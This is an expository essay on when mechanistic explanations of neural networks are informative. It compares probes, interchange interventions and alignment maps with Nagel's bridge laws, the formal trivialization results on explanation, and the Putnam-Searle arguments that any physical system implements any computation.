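# When does a mechanistic explanation of a neural network say something? Limits on probes and added assumptions

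## What does it mean to explain a neural network by its mechanism?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain the behaviour of artificial neural networks by the computations inside them. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that determine what a network does, so the people who build one do not know in advance how it reaches its answers. Researchers therefore record the internal states of a trained network, change some of them, and describe what they find in ordinary terms, such as that some neurons detect curves or that others register whether two objects are the same. Because the network contains only numbers, every such description depends on an assumption about which numbers go with which words, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about which of these assumptions are acceptable.

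### Weights, activations and three kinds of claim

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. As *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines it, the first layer takes the input, each later layer takes the previous layer's output, and the last gives a probability for every possible answer. In the simplest networks, a layer consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by factors called weights, adds up the products and applies a non-linear step to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The neurons' outputs for a given input are called activations. The activations of one layer form a vector, a list of numbers that can also be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

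Anyone who has a network's weights can write the whole network as one enormous formula. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) accept this for large language models, the networks behind chatbots, but argue that the formula alone would be useless for explaining why a model behaves as it does in a particular case. An explanation has to pick out something among the network's many numbers and describe what it does.

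The most modest claim of this kind is that some property of the input can be read from the activations. To test it, a researcher runs the network on many labeled inputs, such as sentences with every noun marked, and trains a separate model, called a probe, to predict the property from the activations alone. If the probe does well, the activations contain information about nouns, but the network may not use that information. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

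Claims about circuits are stronger. Researchers can draw a network as a graph, with points for its components and arrows for the numbers that pass between them. A circuit is a part of this graph that researchers think is responsible for a certain behaviour. The evidence comes from interventions, in which the researcher overwrites part of the network's internal state during a run and observes the output. Suppose a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and the same sentence about Germany with "Berlin". The researcher stores one component's activations from the France sentence, then runs the Germany sentence and, halfway through, replaces that component's activations with the stored ones. If the model now answers "Paris", the component carries something that the choice between the two answers depends on.

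The most ambitious claim is that a network carries out a particular algorithm. This means that parts of its internal state correspond to the variables of some simpler procedure, and that changing a part has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable. This relation is called causal abstraction. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the usual way of looking for it "what-then-where". Researchers first write down a candidate algorithm, then search the activations for places where its variables might be.

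### The hierarchical equality task

The hierarchical equality task is a small example that shows what this involves. The input is four objects, a, b, c and d, and the correct answer is "true" if the statements a = b and c = d are both true or both false. Psychologists have used versions of the task since the 1980s to test for abstract reasoning, because it requires comparing two relations, not just two objects. Humans and chimpanzees can do it.

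The obvious algorithm has two inner variables. The first, *left*, is true when a = b, and the second, *right*, is true when c = d. The algorithm computes both and then checks whether they agree. On the input (3, 3, 5, 8), *left* is true and *right* is false, so the answer is false.

Now suppose that *right* had been true in this computation and everything else had stayed the same. We can arrange this by taking the value of *right* from another input, such as (1, 2, 4, 4), where c and d are equal. *Left* and *right* are then both true, and the answer changes to true. This operation is an interchange intervention. The original input, (3, 3, 5, 8), is the base, and the input that supplies the borrowed value is the source. The algorithm normally returns false for both inputs, so the new answer is not copied from the source.

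What would it take for a network to respond in the same way? Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a network that is small enough to check by hand. Its first layer has four neurons, with the activations

max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a), max(0, c − d), max(0, d − c),

where max(0, x) is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The first two activations are both zero exactly when a = b, and the last two are both zero exactly when c = d. Write p for the gap between a and b and q for the gap between c and d. The remaining layers work out

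output = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q),

and an output of zero counts as "true", anything above zero as "false". If both gaps are zero the output is zero. If only one is zero, a hundredth of the other gap is left over, and the answer is false. If neither is zero, the subtraction normally wipes out the difference and the answer is true again. (It fails to do so when one gap is more than 199 times the other, which cannot happen with whole numbers from 0 to 199.)

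To compare this network with the algorithm, we have to say which neurons correspond to which variable. The natural choice is to match *left* to the first two neurons of the first layer and *right* to the last two. We then perform an interchange intervention on *right* by running the network on the base and replacing the activations of that layer's last two neurons with those from the source.

| Run | First-layer activations | Output | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
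|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (3, 3, 5, 8) | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 0.03 | false | false |
| Source (1, 2, 4, 4) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.01 | false | false |
| Base, with *right* from the source | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | true | true |
| Base, with *left* from the source | 0, 1, 0, 3 | 0 | true | true |

The two agree in all four rows, but a few agreements prove little. If someone had matched *right* to the fourth neuron alone, the test on this base and source would still succeed, since overwriting the 3 with a 0 gives the same result as before. With (3, 3, 8, 5) as the base instead, the activations are 0, 0, 3, 0. Overwriting the fourth with the source's 0 now changes nothing, so the network still answers "false" while the algorithm answers "true", which shows that the match was wrong.

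For this reason researchers run many interchange interventions and report the share in which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts, called the interchange intervention accuracy. It is 1 when the network and the algorithm always agree, and on a task with two equally common answers, guessing would score near 0.5. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) contains a larger version of the example, in which the objects are three shapes. That gives 81 possible inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources, one for each variable. The paper's handmade network agrees with the algorithm in every case.

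*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that trained networks seldom score so well, and that a single average doesn't show where the disagreements are. A score of 0.9 could come from scattered errors, or from an algorithm that fits most inputs exactly and one type of input not at all. The paper proposes sorting the inputs into groups on which the match is complete.

### Alignment maps

In the handmade network, each variable has its own neurons. Training rarely produces such a neat arrangement, and a single neuron often helps represent several things at once. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this difficulty with a network that only decides whether two inputs are both 1. It has two inner neurons, whose activations are the coordinates of the input point after a 20-degree rotation.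 The network adds the two activations and answers "true" if the sum is above 1.8. It gets all four possible inputs right.

We can compare the network with an algorithm that stores each input in a variable and then checks whether both are 1. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1), and we replace the first variable's base value with its source value. The algorithm now has two 1s and outputs "true". In the network, the neurons' activations are −0.34 and 0.94 on the base input, and 0.60 and 1.28 on the source input. If the first neuron stood for the first variable, replacing −0.34 with 0.60 should also produce "true". But the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network outputs "false".

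The problem is the choice of coordinates. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees gives (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source. If we then replace the base's first coordinate with the source's and rotate the result forward again, the neurons receive 0.60 and 1.28. These sum to 1.88, so the answer is "true", as the algorithm requires.

The rotation in this example is an alignment map. An alignment map is any invertible function that re-describes the activations so that researchers can match parts of the new description to the variables of an algorithm. They make the swap in the new description, then invert the function to turn the result back into activations and run the rest of the network.

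Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network beforehand. Geiger, Wu and colleagues find one by gradient descent, leaving the network unchanged and adjusting the rotation so that more of the interchange interventions come out as the algorithm predicts. They tested this on a three-layer network that had learned hierarchical equality. In the first layer, which had sixteen neurons, the best rotation for *left* and *right* reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.00, while a brute-force search over groups of whole neurons reached at most 0.60. They also tested a rival algorithm that stores the identity of *a* and does the rest in one step. It solves the task equally well, but in the first layer it scored about 0.5 whatever the rotation. The procedure can therefore reject an algorithm even when all its answers are correct, which counts in its favour. But the published scores come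 from the same interventions that the researchers used to fit the rotation.

### Mechanisms and what-if questions

In the philosophy of science, to explain a phenomenon mechanistically is to identify the parts of a system, what they do, and how their organisation produces the phenomenon. Biologists, for example, explain how a nerve cell fires by describing the channels in its membrane that open and close. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI) applies this idea to neural networks, treating neurons, layers and circuits as the parts. His main example is a study by Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI of how an image classifier detects curves. Neurons in the classifier's early layers respond to simple striped patterns, later ones combine these into short lines and slight bends, and others assemble curves from them.

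A network's parts do not come labeled, though. Neurons are the obvious choice of parts, but they often have no clear function of their own. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that a popular technique for finding more meaningful parts finds many or few depending on the experimenter's settings. They doubt that a network has one true division into parts, though many researchers assume it does and therefore see this dependence on settings as a defect. In biology, an organism has mechanisms at the level of organs, cells and molecules, and which level matters depends on what one wants to know. Williams and colleagues also distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state itself, from its content, which is what the state stands for. In the handmade network, the last two neurons are the vehicle and "c = d" is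 the content.

Interventions matter because of a second philosophical idea, interventionism, which James Woodward developed. On this view, X causes Y if some manipulation of X, with everything else held fixed, would change Y. An explanation is good to the extent that it answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The last two rows of the table above give such answers. Someone who knew only that the network gets hierarchical equality right could not have supplied them, because many different mechanisms would do equally well on ordinary inputs.

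### The linking assumption

All three kinds of claim connect a term such as "noun" or "c = d" to the states of a network, and the researcher supplies this connection. A linking assumption is any statement or function that connects the terms of an explanation to the states of the system. A probe is a linking assumption because it classifies activations as "noun" or "not a noun". An alignment map is also one. With circuits, the assumption is less visible because it consists of the researcher's choices about what each component stands for and which values to overwrite it with.

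If researchers may choose these assumptions freely, the explanation can become worthless. For example, a network with random weights has learned nothing, but it may still give different activations for every input. One could list all the activation vectors that occur and write beside each whether c = d for that input. The list would give the correct value of *right* every time, but the comparison of c with d would be entirely in the list. An explanation is trivial in this sense if it meets the formal requirements but would have been available whatever the system was like inside.

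Interventions do not solve this problem if the alignment map is unrestricted. A list cannot make the network respond correctly to a swap, but the map determines what counts as a swap, and Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that even someone who believes a network carries out one definite algorithm still needs evidence to identify it. Long before mechanistic interpretability, Ernest Nagel raised a version of this worry about bridge laws, the extra premises that scientists need when they derive one theory from another.

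## Why did Nagel hold that a valid derivation can be trivial?

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), the philosopher Ernest Nagel defines a reduction as the explanation of a theory, or of a set of experimental laws, by another theory, usually one developed for a different subject. He calls the explaining theory the primary science and what it explains the secondary science. Newton's mechanics absorbed Galileo's laws of falling bodies without any translation, because both describe motion in terms of distance, time and speed. Reductions are difficult when the secondary science has terms that the primary science lacks.

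Nagel's example is temperature. Someone who says that a glass of milk is at 10 °C means roughly that a thermometer in it would show 10, and may never have heard of molecules. They may later read that the temperature of a gas is the mean kinetic energy (energy of motion) of its molecules, and that a single molecule has no temperature. How can a theory about molecules explain a law about temperature if the theory doesn't contain the term "temperature"?

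### From molecules to the gas law

The Boyle-Charles law relates the pressure p, the volume V and the absolute temperature T of a gas:

pV = kT,

where k is a constant for a given mass of gas. Physicists established it by experiment, and it holds well for gases far above the temperature at which they turn liquid. Nagel sketches how to derive it from the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a crowd of moving molecules.

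The theory assumes that the molecules are perfectly elastic spheres of equal mass, very small compared with the distances between them. They obey Newton's laws, and forces act on them only when they hit each other or the walls. Since nobody can follow the individual molecules, the theory adds a statistical assumption. If we divide the container into many small cells and the possible velocities into many small intervals, a molecule is equally likely to occupy any combination of cell and interval, whatever the other molecules are doing, subject to some qualifications about the total energy.

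Nagel leaves the calculation to the textbooks, but a simplified version is short. Take a cubic container with sides of length L, and a molecule of mass m that moves towards one wall at speed u. It hits that wall once every 2L/u seconds, and each time it bounces back it transfers a momentum of 2mu. The average force is therefore mu²/L. Dividing by the area of the wall, L², gives a pressure of mu²/V. Because the molecules move equally in all three directions, u² is on average one third of the squared total speed v². Adding up all the molecules gives

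pV = 2E/3,

where E is the mean kinetic energy of a molecule, ½mv², times the number of molecules.

There is no temperature in this equation. But a comparison with pV = kT shows what would have to be true for the gas law to follow, namely

2E/3 = kT.

Nagel adds this equation as a further postulate, and the Boyle-Charles law then follows logically from the theory. He found the postulate by comparing what the theory implies with the law he wanted to derive and writing down whatever was missing. So far, there is no other reason to accept it.

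### Connectability and derivability

Nagel draws two formal conditions from this example. The first is connectability. The conclusion of a valid deduction cannot normally contain a term that its premises lack. So if the laws of the secondary science contain a term that the primary science lacks, the derivation needs added assumptions that connect what the term stands for with things the primary science already describes. Later philosophers call these assumptions bridge laws. The second condition, derivability, is that all the laws of the secondary science follow logically from the primary science together with these assumptions.

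Nagel discusses exceptions to the rule about new terms in a long footnote. We can infer "p or q" from any statement p, where q can be about anything. Nagel answers that this kind of inference could never produce the gas law. Since q is arbitrary, the same steps would also produce the denial of the gas law, which is impossible unless the kinetic theory is inconsistent.

Another footnote describes an easy way to meet both conditions. Suppose a bridge law has the form "A if and only if B", where A is a term of the secondary science and B a term of the primary one. We can then take any law about A and replace A with B. If the primary theory does not imply the resulting statement, we can add it to the theory as a new postulate, and the original law follows. John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim had shown in 1956 that two-way links guarantee derivability this way. Nagel accepts the logic but leaves open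 whether such a reduction would be satisfactory, because the new postulate might have experimental support and still add almost nothing to what the theory explains.

Nagel holds that a bridge law may be one of three kinds of statement. It may state a connection between meanings, which can be established just by analysing the words. It may be a convention, by which scientists decide to let a measurable quantity stand for a theoretical one. Or it may state a fact, in which case it needs evidence, and scientists must in principle be able to find out about each side of the link separately.

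The temperature postulate does not state a connection between meanings, since people understood thermometers without knowing anything about molecules. Nagel finds it harder to decide whether the postulate is a convention or a factual claim. Physicists cannot measure the energy of the molecules directly, which suggests that they simply decided to let temperature be its measure, but they can calculate that energy from other experiments on gases. He concludes that the answer depends on how one sets out the theory. If the postulate is the only link between molecules and measurements, no experiment can test it, and it works as a convention. If a physicist first links other parts of the theory to viscosity and the flow of heat, she can calculate the molecular energy from those and check whether it is proportional to the temperature, so the postulate is a hypothesis that could turn out false.

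Nagel argues that the extra postulate is still needed even if physicists define temperature as molecular energy, because the new definition changes what the derivation proves. The derivation's last line will look exactly like the Boyle-Charles law, but that law is about temperature in the old sense, which is tied to thermometers. Getting from that line to the law requires assuming that whatever has a temperature in the old sense also has the corresponding temperature in the new sense. This assumption is the same postulate, and it isn't true by definition.

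### What the formal conditions leave out

Nagel writes that the two formal conditions "do not suffice to distinguish trivial from noteworthy scientific achievements". If we can choose any premises we like, it is not hard to find some from which a given science follows. He imagines someone formally deducing modern nuclear physics from purely mechanical assumptions. He thinks no working physicist would take this seriously as a reduction to classical mechanics unless the assumptions had good evidence behind them and were also of some use in research.

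Nagel therefore adds conditions that are not about logical form. One is that the assumptions of the primary science should be supported by evidence, though they need not be known to be true, which would be far too strict a requirement. The kinetic theory meets this condition. Chemists had found fixed quantitative relations in how substances combine, and these supported the existence of molecules before anyone reduced thermodynamics to mechanics. The laws of motion had support from many fields unrelated to gases.

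The temperature postulate is more vulnerable. Nagel asks us to suppose that the Boyle-Charles law was the only experimental law that followed from the kinetic theory. The law was already known, and we would learn nothing from the derivation about gases near the point where they liquefy. Worse, the derivation would depend on a postulate supported only by the evidence for the Boyle-Charles law itself, which is what Nagel means by an ad hoc assumption. Every step would still be valid, but he says the theory would be "dead wood from which only artificially suspended fruit could be gathered".

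In fact the theory does much more. The Boyle-Charles law is only accurate for ideal gases, because the derivation assumes that molecules take up no room and exert no forces at a distance. Physicists can drop these two simplifications and keep the rest of the theory, including the link between temperature and energy. They then obtain van der Waals' law, which in its usual form is

(p + a/V²)(V − b) = kT.

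Here b allows for the space the molecules occupy and a for the attraction between them. If both are zero, the new law becomes the Boyle-Charles law. The new law describes real gases better than the old one. Nagel requires reductions in general to suggest new laws or correct existing ones, not just reproduce what the secondary science already contained.

The theory also connects laws that had seemed independent. Classical thermodynamics assumes the Boyle-Charles law and the second law (that the entropy of a closed system never decreases) separately, whereas statistical mechanics implies both. Nagel is more impressed by a connection between numbers. According to the kinetic theory, equal volumes of any two gases at the same temperature and pressure contain equally many molecules. The number of molecules in a standard quantity of gas is Avogadro's number, and the constant k in the gas law depends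 on it, as do constants in the laws of specific heats. Scientists can also calculate Avogadro's number from Brownian motion (the jittering of small particles in a fluid) and from the structure of crystals, and the results agree closely. If physicists had invented the temperature postulate merely to rescue one equation, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that measurements on crystals gave the right number. The agreement also means that evidence for any one of these laws indirectly supports the others.

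Under these conditions, whether one theory reduces to another depends on what is known at the time. Thermodynamics reduces to statistical mechanics, but not to the mechanics of 1700, which had no assumptions about the statistics of molecules. Even a successful reduction may be of little use to people working in the field. Nagel thought, for example, that the gene theory of heredity would remain a better tool for studying inheritance than quantum mechanics, even if biology were reducible to physics.

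### Can stricter logic exclude trivial explanations?

Evidence, fertility and agreement between measurements are matters of degree, so a definition that rejects trivial explanations by their form would be more convenient. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, tried to write one for a simpler case, the explanation of a single fact E. Under their definition, an explanation consists of a general theory T and a statement C about particular things, such as the starting conditions of an experiment. Both must be true, and together they must imply E.

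This is far too generous, as they noticed themselves, because it would let any true law explain any fact. For example, let T be the law "All metals are good conductors of heat" and E the fact "Mount Everest is snowcapped". T implies that if the Eiffel Tower is metal, it is a good conductor of heat. Let C be the statement that if this conditional is true, then Mount Everest is snowcapped. C is true because Everest is snowcapped. T and C together imply E, and neither does so alone.

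Hempel and Oppenheim argued that if T is true, we can find out that C is true only by looking at Mount Everest, so the fact ends up explaining itself. They therefore added a condition about verification, that some set of basic statements compatible with T must imply C without implying E. A basic statement ascribes a property or relation to named things, or denies that they have it. The Everest example fails this test because we could establish C without looking at Everest only by finding that the Eiffel Tower is metal and conducts badly, which T rules out.

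Hempel and Oppenheim allowed some self-explanation because they had found that perfectly good explanations contain it. For example, a copper rod conducts electricity because all copper does. The premise "The rod is copper" and the conclusion "The rod conducts" both imply "The rod is copper or it conducts". That much of the conclusion was already in the premise about the rod, and the law supplies the rest. They stated as a theorem, without giving the proof, that the conclusion of every explanation of this type splits up in the same way, and they saw no natural place to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable amounts of self-explanation.

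Eberle, Kaplan and Montague proved in *Hempel and Oppenheim on Explanation* (1961), published the same year as Nagel's book, that the definition still allows explanations connecting almost any theory with almost any particular fact. The philosopher Wesley Salmon works through a version of their argument in *The First Decade (1948-57)*. It starts with a theory T, "Everything is F", and an unrelated fact, "a is H". In Salmon's illustration, the theory is that everyone is imperfect and the fact is that Carl Hempel is male. The argument also uses a third property G, being a philosopher, and a second person b, W. V. Quine.

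From T we derive a weaker theory, T': for all x and y, either x is F, or if y is G then y is H. This amounts to "Either everyone is imperfect or all philosophers are male", which is true because everyone is imperfect. We take C to be "If b is F or a is not G, then a is H", which is true because a is H. The derivation, slightly shortened, is as follows.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
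| 1 | For all x and y: Fx, or if Gy then Hy | T' |
| 2 | If Fb or not Ga, then Ha | C |
| 3 | Fb, or if Ga then Ha | line 1, with b for x and a for y |
| 4 | If Fb, then Ha | line 2 |
| 5 | If not Ga, then Ha | line 2 |
| 6 | If Ga, then Ha | lines 3 and 4: if Fb is true, Ha is true anyway; if not, line 3 leaves only this |
| 7 | Ha | lines 5 and 6: Ga is either true or false |

Neither T' nor C alone implies that Hempel is male. T' would still be true if everyone were imperfect and Hempel were a woman, and C would still be true if Quine were perfect and Hempel were a philosopher but not male. The condition about verification doesn't rule out the derivation either. The statements "b is not F" and "a is G" establish C without implying that a is H, and they are consistent with T'. The construction needs T' rather than the stronger T because these statements contradict T. So, by the definition,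 T' explains why Hempel is male.

Salmon points out that, strictly speaking, T' does the explaining, not T. Kaplan (1961), in *Explanation Revisited*, thinks it reasonable to require that if a theory explains a fact, any stronger theory that implies that theory also explains the fact. Under this requirement, human imperfection itself explains Hempel's sex.

Kaplan traces the fault to the word "compatible". Hempel and Oppenheim required only that some possible set of basic statements establish C, when they should have required a set of true ones. Suppose we try to explain why a diamond, which is not a metal, conducts heat well, using the law that all metals conduct heat well. Let C be "This diamond is a metal or it conducts heat well". C is true, and together with the law it implies that the diamond conducts heat well. C passes the test because "This diamond is a metal" would establish it,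 even though that statement is false. Kaplan therefore allows only true basic statements as starting conditions. In the argument about Hempel, "b is not F" is false because everything is F, so only "a is H", the fact to be explained, is left to establish C.

Jaegwon Kim proposed a different repair in 1963. As Salmon describes it, one first rewrites C as a series of "or" statements joined by "and", none of which may be implied by the fact to be explained. Here C becomes "b is not F or a is H" and "a is G or a is H". The fact to be explained, "a is H", implies both, so Kim's condition rules out the construction. Salmon considers the repair successful, but Morgan's *Kim on Deductive Explanation* (1970) had already shown that the definition with Kim's additions is open to a trivialization very similar to the original.

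Kaplan proved that none of the 1961 arguments works against his own version, but his conditions still restrict the theory T too little. Salmon compares two statements: no gold sphere has a mass above 100,000 kg, and no enriched uranium sphere has a mass above 100,000 kg. If both are true, the uranium statement is a matter of physical law, because a few kilograms are enough to start a chain reaction, while the gold statement is true by accident. They have the same form, and Kaplan's definition accepts either as a theory. If there were a lead sphere of 200,000 kg, the gold statement would "explain" why it is not made of gold.

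The choice of vocabulary causes similar trouble. Hempel and Oppenheim invented the word "ferple" for anything that is either an apple in a certain basket at a certain time or a sample of ferric oxide. If the apples happen to be red, "Everything ferple is red" is true and looks like a law. They wanted to allow only "purely qualitative" terms, which do not depend on any particular object, but conceded that they could not define such terms precisely. Nelson Goodman argued that there is no absolute distinction. His word "grue" applies to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. We find "grue" contrived because its definition mentions a date, but someone who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green".

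Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, regards the 1961 critique as a friendly attempt to remove technical flaws, but he came to believe that purely formal definitions of explanation are bound to be inadequate. Nagel's problem is harder than the one these definitions address, because in a reduction what is explained is itself a law. Hempel and Oppenheim left out explanations of laws because they had no criterion for separating them from trivial derivations. For example, Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow from the conjunction of Kepler's laws and Boyle's law, but nobody would call that an explanation. They also follow from Newton's laws, and that is one of the best explanations in science.

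Nagel set formal conditions to prevent a law from explaining itself. An explanation of a universal law, for example, must have more than one premise, and all its premises must be universal. *A Trivialization of Nagel's Definition of Explanation for Statistical Laws* (Cooke 1980) extends the criticism to Nagel's treatment of laws about probabilities. That treatment is a separate part of Nagel's work, and his nonformal conditions on reduction do not depend on it.

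### Later views of bridge laws

Philosophers who accept Nagel's general approach disagree about how strong a bridge law has to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, Kenneth Schaffner is among those who read bridge laws as identities or lawlike connections between properties. Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010) represent a weaker reading, which requires only that the two properties reliably occur together. The difference affects what a reduction explains, because showing only that temperature in a gas and molecular energy occur together leaves open why they do, a question that doesn't arise if they are identical.

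Critics have also questioned the model as a whole. New Wave reductionists complained that it doesn't fit how scientists actually carry out reductions. Kemeny and Oppenheim held that a new theory should explain the phenomena the old theory dealt with, but that deriving the old theory itself is unnecessary. Successful reductions also often correct the laws they are supposed to derive, as van der Waals' law corrects the Boyle-Charles law. Schaffner, and Nagel in a later paper, answered that a derivation may include approximations and limits on where a law applies. In the philosophy of mind, many materialists accept that every particular mental event is a physical event but deny that the categories of psychology reduce to physical ones. If they are right, each headache is a brain event, but there may be no bridge law for headaches in general.

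### Bridge laws, probes and alignment maps

Probes and alignment maps do the same job as bridge laws. The word "noun" does not occur in the formula for a language model, just as "temperature" does not occur in Newton's laws, so a probe has to connect the word with the activations. The handmade network for hierarchical equality fits Nagel's scheme almost exactly. Its weights serve as the primary science. The bridge laws are that *left* is true if and only if the first two activations are zero, and that *right* is true if and only if the last two are. Together with the formula for the output, these laws imply that, for whole numbers from 0 to 199, the network answers "true" exactly when *left* and *right* agree.

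Nagel's question about the status of the link also applies here. "c = d" does not mean the same as "the last two activations are zero". A researcher could make the link a convention by saying that a network "represents c = d" whenever a certain probe gives a positive result. This would repeat the mistake of redefining temperature, because the statement would then be about the probe's output, while readers would still take it to be about how the network solves the task. If the link is instead a factual claim, it needs evidence beyond the fit that suggested it.

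Nagel's worry about the lone gas law applies most directly to the trained version of that network, because Geiger, Wu and colleagues obtained their perfect score on the same interventions they had used to fit the rotation. The temperature postulate would be in a similar position if its only support were the law it was introduced to derive. The comparison somewhat understates the evidence for the rotation, since the same procedure failed with a rival algorithm, which makes its success with *left* and *right* informative. That success still falls far short of what the kinetic theory achieved. A closer parallel would be a map that also worked for cases outside the fitting, or several unrelated methods that identified the same part of the activations.

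The comparison fails in other respects. Molecules were still a conjecture when physicists developed the kinetic theory, so it made sense for Nagel to ask for independent evidence about the lower level. A network's lower level is completely known, so Nagel's demand for a well-supported primary science rules nothing out.

The uncertainty is at the upper level instead. Physicists had thermometers and a well-tested gas law before they had a theory to derive it from. Researchers studying a network usually start with an algorithm they wrote themselves and want to know whether the network carries it out. They can check whether c equals d in a given input, but they have no way, apart from the alignment map, to detect whether the network contains the variable *right* or to measure its value. A bridge law in physics connects two things that scientists can investigate separately, while an alignment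 map also has to serve as the evidence that one of the two is present.

The links also differ in how much they can be adjusted. The temperature postulate applies to every ideal gas and has a single constant, k, which Avogadro's number ties to other kinds of measurements. A rotation of the sixteen activations in the trained network's first layer has 120 independent angles, which gradient descent sets for only that layer of that network. More general maps can be adjusted even more.

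Nagel could assume that a bridge law was something like a short equation between two quantities. If a bridge law can be any pairing of terms with states, a long enough list of pairings is enough for a derivation. Some philosophers have concluded from this that every physical object carries out every computation.

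## Does every physical system carry out every program?

The simplest description of a program is a finite automaton, a list of states with a rule that gives the next state for each one. An automaton with two states, A and B, might go from A to B and from B back to A. A physical system that carries out an automaton implements it. *Implementation and Interpretation* (Danielle Williams, 2023) traces the plainest definition of implementation to Hilary Putnam's papers of the 1960s. Under this definition, we map the system's physical states to states of the automaton, and the system implements the automaton if its states then follow one another as the rule requires. This mapping is a linking assumption, and the definition allows any mapping.

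Philosophers cared about the definition because of computational functionalism, the view that to have a mind is to implement the right program, whatever one is made of. Putnam did more than anyone to establish this view, but, as *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) notes, he later supplied the best-known argument against it. If every object implements every program, functionalists have to accept that a rock has a mind.

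### Water, walls and rocks

Ian Hinckfuss raised the problem in a discussion in 1978, and William Lycan retold his example in a 1981 paper, which Williams quotes. In the example, a transparent pail of spring water stands in the sun. Currents circulate in it, bacteria breed, and even more happens at the molecular level. For a short time, some of these events might happen to match the steps of a human being's program. If they did, a functionalist would have to say that the water was briefly conscious.

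Mark Sprevak, who surveyed these arguments in 2018, finds Hinckfuss's argument weak. According to Williams, Sprevak objects that Hinckfuss described an unusual implementation that might exist but gave no reason to think any pail contains one.

John Searle made a bolder claim in 1990. He wrote that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run any program, including any that the brain runs. Searle concluded that physics alone does not make something a computer, and that someone has to describe it as one. He did not explain how to find the pattern, but assumed that the wall had so many molecules that there must be one.

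Putnam gave a proof, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), that every ordinary open system, meaning one exposed to outside influences, implements every finite automaton without inputs or outputs, for as many steps as we like. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) goes through the argument. The argument's main assumption is that a rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, because changing light and gravity from its surroundings keep affecting it. Putnam divides the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven minutes and collects all the states the rock passes through in each minute. He then groups the states from the odd minutes as A and those from the even minutes as B, so the rock has run the automaton that goes A, B, A, B, A, B, A.

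A clock that steps through four states, s1 to s4, can run two different automata, depending on how we assign its states. The first automaton alternates between A and B, and the clock runs it if we assign s1 and s3 to A, and s2 and s4 to B. The second goes from P to Q to R and then stays at R. The same clock runs it if we assign s1 to P, s2 to Q, and both s3 and s4 to R.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
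|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
| First automaton | A | B | A | B |
| Second automaton | P | Q | R | R |

The clock contributes four different states in a fixed order. We had to work out the last two rows ourselves by following each automaton's rule. Similarly, the list of activation vectors for the random network already contained every comparison of c with d.

The theorem does not cover automata with inputs and outputs, because a rock doesn't respond to inputs such as keystrokes. Putnam argued instead that a system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. Chalmers illustrates this with two machines. One outputs zero whatever number it receives. The other works out whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. If Putnam is right, anything that implements the first also implements the second. Functionalism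 would then reduce to behaviourism, the view that having mental states is only being disposed to behave in certain ways. This weaker result is closer to the problem of explaining a neural network, where everyone can observe the inputs and outputs and the disagreement is about what happens in between.

### Newman's objection to Russell

The mathematician Max Newman found a similar difficulty sixty years earlier. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that, apart from our own perceptions, we know only the structure of the physical world. We know how things are related, but not what the things or the relations are like in themselves. Two relations have the same structure if we can pair off the things they connect so that one relation holds between two things exactly when the other holds between their partners. For example, "taller than" among four people has the same structure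 as "older than" among four buildings, provided there are no ties.

Newman objected in 1928 that such knowledge amounts to almost nothing. Suppose someone tells us that some relation among four coins on a table has the same structure as "older than" among the four buildings. We can make this true without examining the coins by pairing each coin with a building and saying that one coin "precedes" another if its building is older. In logic any set of ordered pairs is a relation, so "precedes" counts even though it has nothing to do with the coins' positions or what they are made of. We therefore learn from the statement only that there are four coins. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman. To exclude "precedes", he would have had to say which relations are real, which requires knowing more than structure.

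Putnam allows himself less freedom than this. His proof uses a real relation, that one state follows another in time, and he chooses only how to group the states. That choice is still enough to make a rock that never repeats a state count as carrying out any program.

### What would have happened otherwise

Most replies to Putnam add a condition to the plain definition of implementation. Some conditions limit which mappings we may use, while others limit only which systems qualify. The second kind can exclude a rock, but it may not help us decide between two accounts of the same computer, because it leaves us free to choose the mapping.

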